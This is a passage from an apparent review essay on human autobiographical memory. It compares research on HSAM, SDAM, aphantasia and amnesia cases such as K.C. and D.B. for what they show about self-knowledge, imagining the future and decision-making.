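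Temperament can't be the whole explanation, since far more people are imaginative or obsessive than have HSAM. Temperament and memory seem most likely to reinforce each other in people who already have some unusual capacity to retain events. Researchers could test this by giving the questionnaires to siblings of people with HSAM. If those with ordinary memories were also unusually absorbed and fantasy-prone, exceptional memory could not have caused these traits in them.

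### How well people judge their own memory

The Survey of Autobiographical Memory is a common measure of how well people think they remember their lives. Palombo, Levine and two colleagues published it in 2013, after reducing 102 statements to 26. People rate how much they agree with statements about remembering events, remembering facts, finding their way around and imagining the future. One of the eight statements about events is "When I remember events, I remember a lot of details."

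In *Troubled past*, Setton, Lockrow and colleagues (2021) checked the survey against tests in 203 younger and 184 older adults. Of these, 257 also took the Autobiographical Interview. Their ratings of their memory for events correlated with the number of internal details they gave at only 0.13, so the ratings accounted for less than 2% of the differences between people in the number of details. This correlation disappeared when the researchers allowed for how much each person talked. Among the 354 people who took laboratory tests of episodic memory, such as learning lists of words, the correlation between ratings and test scores was −0.02.

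The older adults did far worse than the younger ones on the laboratory tests and gave fewer internal details in the interview, yet the two groups rated their memory for events almost identically, perhaps because people compare themselves with others their own age. People who were more confident in their abilities in general also rated their memories higher, so the survey may partly measure confidence.

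Other results are mixed. Setton and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 217 adults in which Clark and Maguire found no relationship between the survey and tested autobiographical memory. They also cite Armson and colleagues, who took people on a staged audio tour and tested them a week later. This may be a fairer test than an interview, in which people can choose stories they have told many times. People who had rated their memory for events more highly recalled more about the tour, but so did people who had rated their memory for facts more highly. The result therefore doesn't show that the survey measures memory for events in particular.

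Despite these findings, the survey can still be useful for studying SDAM, because a person's report of reliving an event may be accurate even if it doesn't predict how many details they can list. The ratings correlated more strongly (0.29) with how vividly people said they could picture the events they described in the interview. Both measures are self-reports, however, so people who tend to give high ratings would raise the correlation. Five people with HSAM scored higher than controls on the survey, and the three original SDAM cases scored lower, but researchers had found those three because they had complained about their memory. A low score therefore justifies further testing but isn't enough to diagnose SDAM.

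### The overlap between SDAM and aphantasia

*Connection Between Aphantasia and SDAM*, an interview with Brian Levine, describes a "significant overlap" between the two conditions. The best available figures are indirect. In *Invisible variations*, Digard, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,436 people who considered their mental imagery either very weak or very vivid. Scores on the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire run from 16 (no imagery at all) to 80. In the survey, 45.9% of those who scored 16 and 49.4% of those who scored from 17 to 23 said they had poor autobiographical memory.

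About half of the people with aphantasia in this survey thought their autobiographical memory was poor, but this does not show that half of them have SDAM. They answered a single question with "yes", "no" or "unsure", nobody tested them, and ordinary forgetfulness could have led some to answer "yes". Many had also found the survey through aphantasia communities, where people discuss memory problems. Digard and colleagues write that researchers have not yet established how often the two conditions occur together.

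The researchers looked for subtypes among 3,883 of the people with aphantasia and found three groups. One group, with about 29% of people, tended to have poor autobiographical memory along with trouble recognising faces and finding their way. The other two groups had weak imagery but few other problems. The researchers could confidently place only 63% of people in a single group, but the pattern suggests that weak imagery alone need not produce poor autobiographical memory.

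Aphantasia could be common among people with SDAM even if most people with aphantasia do not have SDAM. Suppose that 40 people in a thousand have aphantasia, close to one published estimate, and that 10 have SDAM, a figure invented for this example. Even if all 10 had aphantasia, only a quarter of the people with aphantasia would have SDAM. Findings about people with aphantasia would then mostly describe people who can relive their pasts to some extent. This limits what the next two studies can show about SDAM.

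### Using memories to feel like the same person

Wantzen and Witt (2026), in *Impact of aphantasia on identity and directive function of autobiographical memory*, compared 25 people from a French aphantasia association with 29 controls from the University of Dijon. Most were women in their twenties. The researchers chose the first group for weak imagery, not for SDAM. Everyone filled in the Thinking About Life Experiences scale online. Its fifteen items measure how often people think or talk about their past to feel continuous with their earlier selves, to guide their behaviour, or to build relationships, from 1 ("almost never") to 5 ("very frequently").

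People with aphantasia used their memories less often than controls did for continuity and guidance, but there was no reliable difference for relationships. The researchers suggest that conversation supplies cues that help people remember, and that knowing facts and repeated events may be enough to talk about the past with a friend. This is plausible. Similarly, Marco Giancotti remembered a restaurant once his wife had told him where it was. But with groups of 25 and 29 people, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so people with aphantasia might still use memories somewhat less in their relationships.

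The scale Wantzen and Witt used measures how often people use memories to feel continuous, not how continuous they feel. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that a lack of imagery seems to affect the sense of self. One item asks how often people think back because they want to feel they are still "the same person". A person could answer "almost never" because their memories don't help, or because they never doubt that they are the same person.

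Earlier research is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Wantzen and Witt cite studies in which people with a less clear self-concept were more likely to use memories to feel that they were the same person over time, so a low score could even be a good sign. The researchers say future work should examine whether people with aphantasia have other ways of developing a sense of self.

The same participants also rated seven qualities of their memories on the Autobiographical Recollection Test. People with aphantasia gave lower ratings on all seven, including reliving, coherence and relevance to their life story. The last two are measures of memories, not of narrative identity. Coherence means that memories "come to me complete, not in pieces with missing bits", and relevance means that memories of events are a central part of one's life story. Giancotti might disagree with both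 statements and still be able to write his year-by-year history.

Within the aphantasia group, people who relived events more also used memories more often for continuity, with a correlation of 0.43. Controls showed no such relationship. The researchers calculated dozens of correlations in two small groups, so a few would probably look reliable by chance. If the result holds up, the simplest explanation is that people use their memories more when those memories are more vivid.

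### How people with aphantasia describe their past

People's own descriptions can help show what low ratings mean. *Behind a dark curtain* (Digard, Schul and Zeman, 2026) analysed written comments and emails from 52 people in the large survey. Twenty-five said their autobiographical memory was poor and 24 said it was good. One person with no mental imagery called their memory for events a "super power", so at least by their own account, some people can remember their lives well without imagery.

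Those with poor memories often described distance from their past. One person wrote, "it feels like my past has not really existed" apart from a vague verbal memory. This comes closer to describing a lack of felt continuity than anything on Wantzen and Witt's scale, although it concerns whether the past seems real, not whether the writer is the same person. Others were pleased to live in the present and said they didn't dwell on things or hold grudges, as Susie McKinnon also says of herself.

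Several people thought aphantasia had protected them from the effects of trauma. But one parent with anxiety and depression could recall the births of their children only by looking at pictures or videos, and badly missed being able to bring back good memories at will. The same parent wrote that they had experienced no traumatic events, but that their therapist and psychiatrist would disagree. If the professionals are right, this parent's account of their life leaves out something important, which would be a problem for their narrative identity even if they had a clear idea of their own character.

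Many of the 52 people saw themselves differently after learning about aphantasia. Some were delighted that their experience had a name, while one felt cheated of a more passionate life. Others began to wonder what else about themselves they had missed, and a few noticed signs of autism or attention deficit disorder in themselves. This suggests that personal semantic memory can support some revision of the self-concept without the reliving of past events. However, these people had written to researchers of their own accord, so they probably cared more about the discovery than most people with aphantasia would.

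### False memories, repeated events and identity

Studies of people without HSAM or SDAM hint at which memories matter to the self. *Was that really me?* (2026) compared 103 controls with 88 people who had maladaptive daydreaming, a compulsive immersion in fantasy that causes distress or interferes with life. Participants took memory tests and a questionnaire on self-concept clarity, which is how clear and consistent a person's beliefs about themselves are. The daydreamers averaged 29.1 for clarity and the controls 35.9. The daydreamers also did slightly worse on a test of autobiographical memory and reported more experiences of remembering things that had not happened.

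The researchers then tested statistically whether memory errors could account for the daydreamers' less clear self-concepts. False memories could account for part of the difference, but missing memories could not. This would make sense if false memories conflict with the other things a person knows about themselves, while gaps only leave them with less information. The result is mildly encouraging for people with SDAM, whose main difficulty is with what they can't recall.

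The daydreamers scored only slightly lower than controls on the autobiographical memory test, though, averaging 6.5 against 7.5, so the study can't show what happens when someone has never relived anything. The cause could also run the other way, because a person who is unsure who they are may be less sure which of their memories are real. Patihis found that people with HSAM were more prone to fantasy than controls but no more likely to say they confused fantasies with memories. Fantasizing might therefore harm their self-concepts less than it seems to harm those of compulsive daydreamers.

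People with SDAM often know what they used to do repeatedly even when they can't recall a single occasion. In *Retrieval processes, phenomenology, and importance for self-identity of unique vs. repeated events*, Markostamou, Tanguay and Kvavilashvili (2026) tested how much such memories matter to people in general. Sixty people, mostly young women, saw everyday words such as "table" and for each recalled a single or repeated event from the past year or from when they were ten to fifteen. They rated from 1 to 5 how central each of the resulting 1,880 memories was to their identity and life story.

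Repeated events averaged 2.50 for importance to identity, and single events averaged 2.22. The difference came entirely from events in the past year, and the two kinds of event were equally important for late childhood. Someone like Giancotti, who remembers baking with his grandfather but no particular afternoon when they did so, may therefore keep a kind of memory that other people consider at least as important to who they are as memories of single events.

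These results call for caution because the cue words mostly brought to mind ordinary events, and a wedding or a death might have scored much higher than any routine. Markostamou and colleagues also found that people pictured repeated events just as vividly as single ones. A person with SDAM may know about the same routines without picturing them at all, and the study can't show whether routines known only as facts would feel as important.

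### A direct test of selfhood in HSAM and SDAM

None of these studies directly measured self-concept clarity, felt continuity or life story in people with HSAM or SDAM. The daydreaming study would be a good model for one that did. Researchers would need people with HSAM, people with ordinary memory, and people with SDAM, some with aphantasia and some without. They should also include people who have aphantasia but remember their lives well, to separate the effects of poor memory from those of weak imagery.

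Everyone would complete the self-concept clarity questionnaire and rate their own traits, with a friend rating the same traits as a check. To measure felt continuity, they could rate how much they feel like the same person they were at fifteen, and how strongly they feel that they themselves did certain things they know they did then. The questions should not mention remembering, because people with SDAM would then score low simply for having SDAM. For the same reason, whoever scores the life stories should count vivid scenes separately from judging whether the events connect and make sense. The researchers would also have to measure depression and anxiety, which could lower a person's self-concept clarity regardless of their memory.

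About 32 people in each group would give researchers a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between daydreamers and controls, and there are enough confirmed cases of HSAM to do this. Showing that two groups are nearly the same takes many more people, probably well over a hundred in each, which is more than the number of people with HSAM identified so far. Finding enough people with SDAM would be easier, because researchers could interview the lowest scorers on the Toronto team's online survey.

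## Imagining the future and making decisions

People use their memories partly to decide what to do next. They can recall what happened last time, and they may also draw on remembered events to imagine future ones. If so, people with HSAM should have an advantage in thinking about the future and people with SDAM a disadvantage.

### The recombination hypothesis

In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people imagine future events by combining details of remembered events in new ways. Suppose an employer in a seaside town offers jobs to Ruth, who has HSAM, and Martin, who has SDAM. Ruth might combine the seafront from a wet childhood holiday with her first lunch alone at her last office, and imagine herself eating a sandwich in the rain in a town where she knows nobody. Martin knows the salary, the rent and that he dislikes long train journeys, but he has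 no relived scenes to combine.

Ruth's imagined lunch could affect her decision because it comes with a feeling. *Predicted and remembered emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2020) notes that people put more effort and resources into gaining or avoiding an outcome when they expect to feel strongly about it. (Linda Levine, who led this research at UC Irvine, is not Brian Levine, who studies SDAM in Toronto.) The simplest prediction is that people with HSAM will imagine detailed futures, forecast their feelings accurately and take distant consequences seriously. People with SDAM should imagine sketchier futures and rely more on facts and rules when they choose. They might also give less weight to distant rewards, which they can't feel in advance.

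The hypothesis has good support in people generally. Remembering and imagining activate many of the same brain regions, including the hippocampus, and damage to these regions can impair both. But the predictions about HSAM and SDAM need further assumptions. Having more memories doesn't necessarily make someone better at combining them, and a detailed forecast can still be wrong. People also use general knowledge to imagine the future, so Martin could work out that he would be lonely at first without picturing any particular lunch.

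### Imagined futures in HSAM

The most direct test involved RS, a woman with HSAM. According to Talbot and colleagues, in 2022 Gibson, Ford and Robinson gave her single words and asked her to imagine an event in her own future for each one. She described the events in more detail than controls did. On tasks unrelated to her life, which used the story of Cinderella and the Cookie Theft, a standard picture of a kitchen scene, she did about as well as controls but repeated herself more.

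This suggests that her advantage is specific to her own life and doesn't come from a generally richer imagination. However, a familiar story and a picture supply much of the content, which may have made it harder for anyone to excel.

It is also odd that RS imagined her future in more detail than controls did, since her free recall of her past was no better than theirs. If people build imagined events from remembered details, someone who is better at one task should probably be better at the other. The different prompts could explain this, since RS was given single words for the future and whole periods of her life for the past. A fairer comparison would use the same words for both.

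RS had no advantage in prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time. Imagining a dental appointment in great detail is evidently a different ability from remembering to go to it.

The Paris Brain Institute reports that TL, the French teenager with the white room, also described imagined future events with far more information about time, place and sensation than an ordinary person could. In *Teenager with hyperthymesia exhibits extraordinary mental time travel abilities*, Dolan (2025) adds that she had a strong feeling of "pre-experience", as if she were remembering something that hadn't happened yet. Her imagined events became slightly less detailed the further they were in the future, as other people's do.

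TL's case fits the recombination hypothesis better than RS's does, because TL described both past and imagined future events in exceptional detail. But the researchers had no control group of their own and didn't use the usual tests of dates and public events to confirm HSAM. Someone who enjoys describing scenes at length could also score highly on both the past and future parts of such a test. Neither case shows whether the imagined events resembled what later happened.

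### Creative thinking

If imagination draws on memories, people with HSAM might have more creative ideas. Some researchers have argued instead that being fixed on past experiences makes it harder to think of anything new. In *Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking*, Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues (2022), including Schacter, compared 14 Italians with HSAM to 28 controls of similar age, sex and education.

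Participants had three minutes each to think of unusual uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe. They also had three minutes to list what would follow if people could fly, if nobody died, or if humans understood the language of animals. Three judges who didn't know the hypothesis scored the answers for number, originality, variety and detail. In another test, participants had to find one word that linked the three words in each of thirty sets, as "bowl" links dust, cereal and fish.

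People with HSAM recalled their lives much better than the comparison group, but the groups showed no overall difference in creativity. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a modest advantage or disadvantage remains possible. Still, the result counts against the idea that having an enormous number of personal memories makes a person strikingly inventive.

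Daviddi and colleagues suggest that people with HSAM may focus too narrowly and compulsively on their own past to use it creatively. That is only a guess, and not everyone with HSAM is obsessive. A simpler explanation is that creativity depends more on how people combine memories than on how many they have. Daviddi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who imagined future events in more detail did better on tests like the brick task, but people who recalled past events in more detail did not.

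### Predicting and remembering feelings about an election

Linda Levine's team tested whether people know how an event will make them feel, a question closer to everyday decisions. Three weeks before the 2016 American presidential election, participants predicted how happy, angry and scared they would be a few days afterwards if Donald Trump won. About two days after Trump's victory, they rated how they felt, and three weeks after the election, they tried to remember those feelings. The team invited all 51 people with HSAM on the university's contact list, and 33 completed the study, along with 957 other people.

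For each occasion, the researchers subtracted the average of a person's anger and fear ratings from their happiness rating. Someone who rated happiness 2, anger 7 and fear 5 would score 2 minus 6, or −4. Scores could range from −8 to 8, and the error was the distance between the score on the day and the predicted or remembered score.

| | 33 people with HSAM | 957 others |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting feelings | 2.11 | 1.89 |
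| Average error in remembering feelings | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in the prediction (1 to 9) | 6.63 | 6.96 |
| Confidence in the memory (1 to 9) | 6.61 | 6.41 |

None of the differences between the groups was reliable. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) rated their memories of their feelings as more detailed than others did, but those memories were not reliably more accurate. They were about as confident in their predictions of their feelings as in their memories of them, even though the predictions were off by nearly twice as much. They also found predicting their feelings more intense than remembering them, which is surprising in people known for vivid memories.

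People with HSAM might not have shown an advantage after only three weeks, since in earlier research they recalled the past week no better than controls. Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021, *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*) therefore questioned the same 33 people and 538 others almost six months after the election. They added fifteen multiple-choice questions about the campaign, such as which congressman's laptop contained new emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton.

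People with HSAM answered 62% of these questions correctly, compared with 51% for the others and the 25% expected from guessing. They had not followed the news more closely than the others or considered the election more important. The advantage was fairly small for people with such unusual memories, perhaps because many of the facts had little connection with their own lives. In an earlier study, people with HSAM were better than controls at remembering what they had told an experimenter about themselves, but no better at remembering the experimenter's own stories.

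For feelings, the researchers converted each person's error into a percentage:

> accuracy = 100 × (1 − error ÷ 16)

A person who had scored 2 after the election and later remembered a 6 would be off by 4 points and get 75%. People with HSAM averaged 91.6% and the others 90.9%, or errors of about 1.3 and 1.5 points. People with HSAM therefore remembered the campaign better than the others did, but remembered their own reactions no better.

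The groups' high scores left limited room for an advantage, and with 33 people the studies could easily have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. Many people could also have answered correctly without remembering anything. Someone who was furious in November and still furious in April could assume they had been furious all along. In both studies, people remembered their feelings more accurately if their views of the result or feelings about it had changed less.

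HSAM should help most when someone has changed their mind, because then only a real memory would give the right answer. In the three-week study, Linda Levine and her colleagues found no sign that the effect of changed opinions differed between the groups, but few people with HSAM can have changed their minds much in that time. When Patihis and colleagues asked people twice, a week apart, how they had felt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, those with HSAM gave slightly more consistent answers about sadness and distress, though not about anger. This is a small hint of an advantage, but consistent answers need not be accurate.

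### Learning from one's own past

These findings matter because learning from experience takes more than knowing what happened. Suppose Ruth once took a job in a small town and left after a year. She may remember the date she started, her desk and what she ate on the first day. To decide whether to take a similar job, she also needs to know how unhappy she was and whether the new job would make her feel the same way. If she now looks back on that year fondly, she may, like anyone, underestimate how unhappy she was, even if she remembers every date correctly.

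On average, participants in the six-month study remembered more anger than they had reported, and less happiness and fear. The more negative their feelings about the result had become, the more they exaggerated their earlier anger. Rebecca Sharrock says she feels old emotions again when she relives an event. Even if she does, they may not precisely match what she felt at the time. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with ratings she made on the day.

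Predicting one's own reactions also tests self-knowledge, and the predictions can be checked, so the election studies provide some of the best evidence on self-concept in HSAM. If people learned what they are like mainly by accumulating remembered episodes, those with HSAM should know themselves unusually well. They didn't, at least when predicting their own reactions. Linda Levine and her colleagues think people rely heavily on general judgements, such as whether a result is good or bad for the country, both to predict their feelings and to reconstruct them.

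An election is an unusual event, and few participants could do much about it. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, people predicted their feelings about ordinary days and minor unpleasant events. They could usually tell which ones would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their errors were small. Ordinary memory may therefore be good enough for most forecasts, leaving people with HSAM little to gain from remembering more. People with SDAM might still forecast less well, since predicting feelings could require some relived experience even if having more doesn't help.

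### Imagined futures in SDAM and aphantasia

People with SDAM can clearly pursue distant goals, although the magazine WIRED presented Susie McKinnon as a woman who could neither remember her past nor imagine her future. Nicholas Watkins searched for an explanation of his memory for decades, and McKinnon went on cruises that had to be arranged in advance, though her husband may have booked them. Neither example shows how well they plan. Even if McKinnon can't picture herself on a ship next spring, she can still know that she wants to go and how much it costs.

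In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) surveyed 267 people with aphantasia and 203 controls of similar average age. Those with aphantasia reported less vivid and less rich imagined futures, as well as less vivid memories. Their spatial abilities seemed unaffected, so they may have no trouble planning a route, for example.

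Dawes and colleagues took their questions about the future from the Survey of Autobiographical Memory. In one, participants rate whether imagining a future event produces "vivid mental images that are specific in time and place". A person without mental images has to disagree, even if they can say exactly where they will be next Tuesday and what might go wrong. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in what imagining is like than of a difference in planning. Dawes and colleagues write that imagery appears to be important for planning and decisions, but their eight questionnaires tested neither. They also recruited participants from online communities interested in imagery and didn't select them for SDAM.

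### How people say they choose, and what experiments have tested

Sharrock's difficulty with planning suggests that even an exceptional memory doesn't guarantee ease in dealing with the future. RS and TL imagine the future in detail, but that may not make them better planners either. Planning also involves setting priorities and giving up alternatives, and vividly imagining a scene might help with these or distract from them.

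Some people with SDAM see an advantage in their way of thinking. *SDAM and Big Picture Thinking*, an essay by a writer with the condition, reports Brian Levine's view that both SDAM and HSAM have benefits as well as costs. The writer explains this as a trade-off between remembering particular episodes and noticing general patterns, with HSAM at the first extreme and SDAM at the second. This could matter for decisions, since someone choosing a restaurant would often do better to consider how good it usually is than to relive one wonderful evening there.

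There doesn't seem to be a strict trade-off between personal memory and general knowledge, though, since a person can apparently be good or bad at both. People with HSAM knew more facts about the election campaign than others did, and RS did better than controls on tests of both general knowledge and personal memory. DR, the Italian woman with SDAM, had trouble with public events and famous people. To show that SDAM helps people notice patterns, researchers would have to test people with SDAM on patterns they hadn't seen before, because they may be wrong about their own strengths.

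There is even less evidence about actual choices. The review by Talbot and colleagues covers HSAM research from 2006 to early 2023, and its summary of results includes nothing on risk-taking, patience, regret or moral choice. The nearest findings concern general traits, such as normal scores for critical thinking and a lower tolerance for ambiguity. The main case studies of SDAM also concentrated on memory. McKinnon says she can't stay angry, and some people with aphantasia say they don't dwell on the past, but these anecdotes about resentment and mood don't show that they feel less regret. Someone can regret selling a house because they know what it is worth now, without reliving the sale.

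Experiments on how people with amnesia make choices offer some guidance, but the brain damage that usually causes amnesia can affect other abilities too. Researchers could fairly easily run a more direct experiment by offering people with HSAM, SDAM and ordinary memories a series of choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one in six months. They could then offer the same choices again after asking everyone to imagine spending the larger sum on a particular occasion. If imagining scenes makes people more patient, this request should have the least effect on people with SDAM. If people with SDAM were as patient as everyone else in the first round, that would be good evidence that a person can care about their own future without being able to imagine living through it.

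## People who lost their memories through brain damage

People with amnesia, the severe memory loss that can follow brain damage, have already taken many of the tests of choice and self-knowledge that people with SDAM have yet to take. Some people with amnesia have no episodic memory left, whereas DR learns stories normally and can describe recent events in ordinary detail. If people can lose all episodic memory and still know what they are like, the smaller deficit in SDAM should not prevent self-knowledge either. But most people with amnesia had ordinary memories for decades, which helped them form a self, while people with SDAM say they have never relived anything. Studies of most people with amnesia can therefore show whether someone needs episodic memory to keep a self, but not whether they needed it to develop one.

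### What K.C. lost

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., had a motorcycle accident in October 1981, when he was thirty. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes him before the accident as a carefree man who worked at a manufacturing plant and spent late nights in bars. The accident left him unconscious for three days and destroyed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not recall a single event from any part of his life, even when he visited his old homes and schools. In family photographs he could name people he had known before the accident, but he could not say anything about the occasion.

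He kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. He knew that he had finished high school, that he had visited New Orleans during college and that his brother was dead. He could also play chess and the piano. But he had great trouble learning anything new, which is an important difference from SDAM. After working in a library for five years, he still couldn't recall its floor plan.

### Whether he knew his own character

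The accident also changed K.C.'s personality. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that he had been something of a daredevil and a roadie for rock bands before the accident, and became calm, content and quiet afterwards. Endel Tulving could therefore test whether K.C. had learned what he was now like, even though K.C. could remember nothing he had done since the accident.

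More than ten years after the accident, Tulving twice asked K.C. which adjectives on a list described him, and asked K.C.'s mother to judge him on the same list. K.C.'s two sets of answers agreed with each other 78% of the time and with his mother's 73% of the time. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) add in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* that his answers matched his mother's view of his present personality, not his earlier one. K.C. had apparently updated his self-concept without remembering any of the behaviour that would have justified the change.

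The 73% is hard to judge on its own. Suppose K.C. and his mother each accepted 70% of the words and rejected the rest. They would agree on 58% by chance, both accepting 49% and both rejecting 9%. The contrast with his old personality is better evidence. However, if his mother found the new K.C. more agreeable than the old one, he could have come closer to her current view just by choosing flattering words.

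### D.B. and his daughter

Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) dealt with the problem of flattery more directly in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*. They studied D.B., a seventy-eight-year-old man who had a heart attack in 1999 and probably suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen. They asked him for a personal event connected with each of 24 words, and he responded to only six. His family judged all six responses to be jumbled fragments of his distant past. Two healthy people of similar age produced an event for every word.

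D.B. had also forgotten many facts about himself. He answered 42% of questions on subjects such as old addresses and teachers' names, while the controls answered 92%. He knew where he was born but not in which year.

The researchers then asked him to rate how well each of 60 adjectives described him, from "not at all" to "definitely", and to repeat the ratings a week later. His daughter rated him on the same adjectives, and both of them also rated her. The controls and their children did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

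| Ratings compared | D.B. | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's self-ratings, a week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Parent's self-ratings and the child's ratings of the parent | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Parent's ratings of the child, a week apart | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Parent's ratings of the child and the child's self-ratings | 0.23 | 0.61 |

D.B.'s self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the ratings that the controls' children gave their own parents. If D.B. and his daughter had agreed only because both preferred pleasant words, this correlation should have been as high as the one between his self-ratings and her ratings of him. A shared preference for pleasant words therefore explains some of their agreement but probably not most of it. D.B. also accepted 14 unflattering words, such as "prejudiced" and "ungrateful", as at least somewhat true of himself.

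The study had only two controls, so it can't establish that D.B. knew himself as well as healthy people do. The contrast between his knowledge of himself and of his daughter is more persuasive, because it concerns the same man on the same test. Memory tests upset him so much that the researchers sometimes had to stop, but he seemed to enjoy rating himself.

### A separate store of trait knowledge

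Klein and colleagues reasoned that D.B. couldn't work out that he was considerate from memories of what he had done, because he had no such memories. His knowledge of his traits also survived much better than his knowledge of other personal facts and of his daughter's character. The researchers concluded that people may store knowledge of their own traits separately from both episodic memory and other semantic memory, though they couldn't rule out that it belongs to a specialised part of semantic memory. Either way, personal semantic memory is probably not all of one kind, since someone can forget the year they were born and still know that they are stubborn.

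W.J., an eighteen-year-old student, forgot most of the previous six or seven months, including her first term at college, after a blow to the head. While amnesic, she rated what she had been like that term, and her ratings agreed with those she made a month later, when her memories had returned. But she still remembered older events, so her case is weaker evidence than D.B.'s that people can know what they are like without any episodic memory.

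Juskenaite and colleagues propose that these people may not need stored knowledge of their traits. Someone who wants to know whether they are independent could briefly imagine facing a difficult problem, notice an inclination to tackle it alone, and conclude that they are. This process, which the researchers call introspective computation, would explain why D.B. could rate himself but not his daughter, since he could consult only his own inclinations. However, he sometimes explained his ratings with remarks such as "I always try to be considerate to others", which sounds more like something he already knew, although he could have expressed a new conclusion in the same words.

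Researchers could separate the two explanations only by testing someone soon after a change of personality, before that person could have learned about it. K.C. had more than ten years to learn about his. Gao and colleagues report that he could learn some new facts through repetition, and a person's own temperament comes up more often than most facts.

*Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., a man who lost his past memories after his brain was short of oxygen. He was unusually uncertain about his traits. Healthy people remember adjectives better after judging whether the words describe themselves than after judging whether they describe someone else, but S.G. did not. His results suggest that amnesia can weaken the self-concept in some people. They don't contradict the results from K.C. and D.B.,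 because a person can be uncertain about their traits and still judge them correctly.

### Whether amnesia traps people in the present

In an interview published in 1985, Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After fifteen seconds K.C. said he didn't know, and described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess". He compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up. According to *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022), this blankness led Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past events to imagine future ones. Other writers went further and described people with amnesia as stuck in time or living in a permanent present.

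Craver and colleagues tested whether K.C. was "stuck in time". He knew that nobody can change the past and that people can change the future "by doing different things". He put ten of fifteen events from his life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were ones he didn't know about, including the time he had his hair permed. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest 1% for living for present pleasure. The paper came out on 26 March 2014, according to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), four days before K.C. died.

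The more important test measured how much K.C. valued future rewards. Researchers can offer someone a choice between $100 in a year and a smaller sum now, and vary the smaller sum until the person has no preference. If that happens at $70, the delay has reduced the value of the $100 by 30%, a reduction called delay discounting. If K.C. had cared only about the present, delayed rewards should have lost value for him unusually fast, whereas he should have taken the larger sum however long the wait if time had meant nothing to him.

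When rewards of $100 and $2,000 were delayed by up to ten years, their value to K.C. dropped by an amount well within the range of 18 controls. He was also more patient for the larger reward, as people generally are. Three other people with amnesia were also about as patient as controls. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues take such results to suggest that a person can value future rewards without being able to imagine their own future in detail.

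K.C.'s patience weakens the prediction that people with SDAM will undervalue distant rewards because they can't feel them in advance, since he was worse at imagining his future than anyone with SDAM seems to be. He might have reached his answers differently from other people, perhaps by following a general rule that waiting for a much larger sum is worthwhile, but people with SDAM could use the same rule.

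### Regret and learning from experience

K.C. also made a common inconsistent choice. He preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but he preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who prefers the $3,000 in one pair should also prefer it in the other. One explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret turning down guaranteed money and getting nothing. *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, by Craver, Cova and colleagues, points out that this explanation predicts that people who can't imagine their futures won't make the inconsistent choice.

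In their 2014 paper, Craver and colleagues read K.C.'s choices as a sign that he was sensitive to possible regret. Gao and colleagues mention that anticipated regret may not cause the inconsistency in anyone, which seems at least as likely. K.C. could define regret as something "you don't like doing or wish that you hadn't done", but he couldn't think of anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret.

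He did badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players must learn from wins and losses which of four decks of cards pay best over time. His poor score could have reflected either recklessness or poor memory for earlier cards. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, therefore gave him a game that didn't depend on remembering earlier rounds. He was neither impulsive nor prone to risk, and usually waited until at least three cards were on the screen.

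Amnesia therefore seems to harm decisions that depend on what happened last time more than decisions in which someone else sets out the options. Most everyday planning also requires a person to think of the options and remember what they decided. K.C. could choose to wait for $2,000, but he would presumably soon have forgotten his choice. People with SDAM have much less trouble with this because they can learn and remember facts.

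### Felt continuity and the life story

No one asked K.C. in these experiments whether he felt like the same person as the young man who had worked for rock bands. Klein and colleagues list an experience of continuity through time as a separate part of the self, and write that some severe cases of amnesia disrupt it, citing Tulving's interview with K.C. as part of their evidence. But K.C.'s blank answer about tomorrow shows only that he couldn't describe the next day. Someone could give that answer without doubting that they would still be the same person the next day.

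There is slightly more evidence about narrative identity. K.C. had trouble supplying the details of fairy tales and Bible stories he had known well, so his difficulty was not limited to his own life. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2017) distinguishes coming up with details from joining them into a coherent story, and concludes that amnesia spares the latter. Someone like K.C. might then be able to tell an ordered, coherent life story without scenes, much like the one Marco Giancotti can write.

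### SA and the missing traits

In October 2013, inflammation damaged the memory of SA, a fifty-three-year-old British maths teacher. When she later read her diary for that year, she didn't recognise a single event and said, "This could be someone else's diary". Charlesworth (2015), in *The Accessibility and Organisation of Self Statements in Autobiographical Memory*, gave her one minute to complete as many sentences beginning "I am" as she could. She completed 15, about as many as the ten women in the comparison group. She said, for example, that she was a mother, married and tall for a woman.

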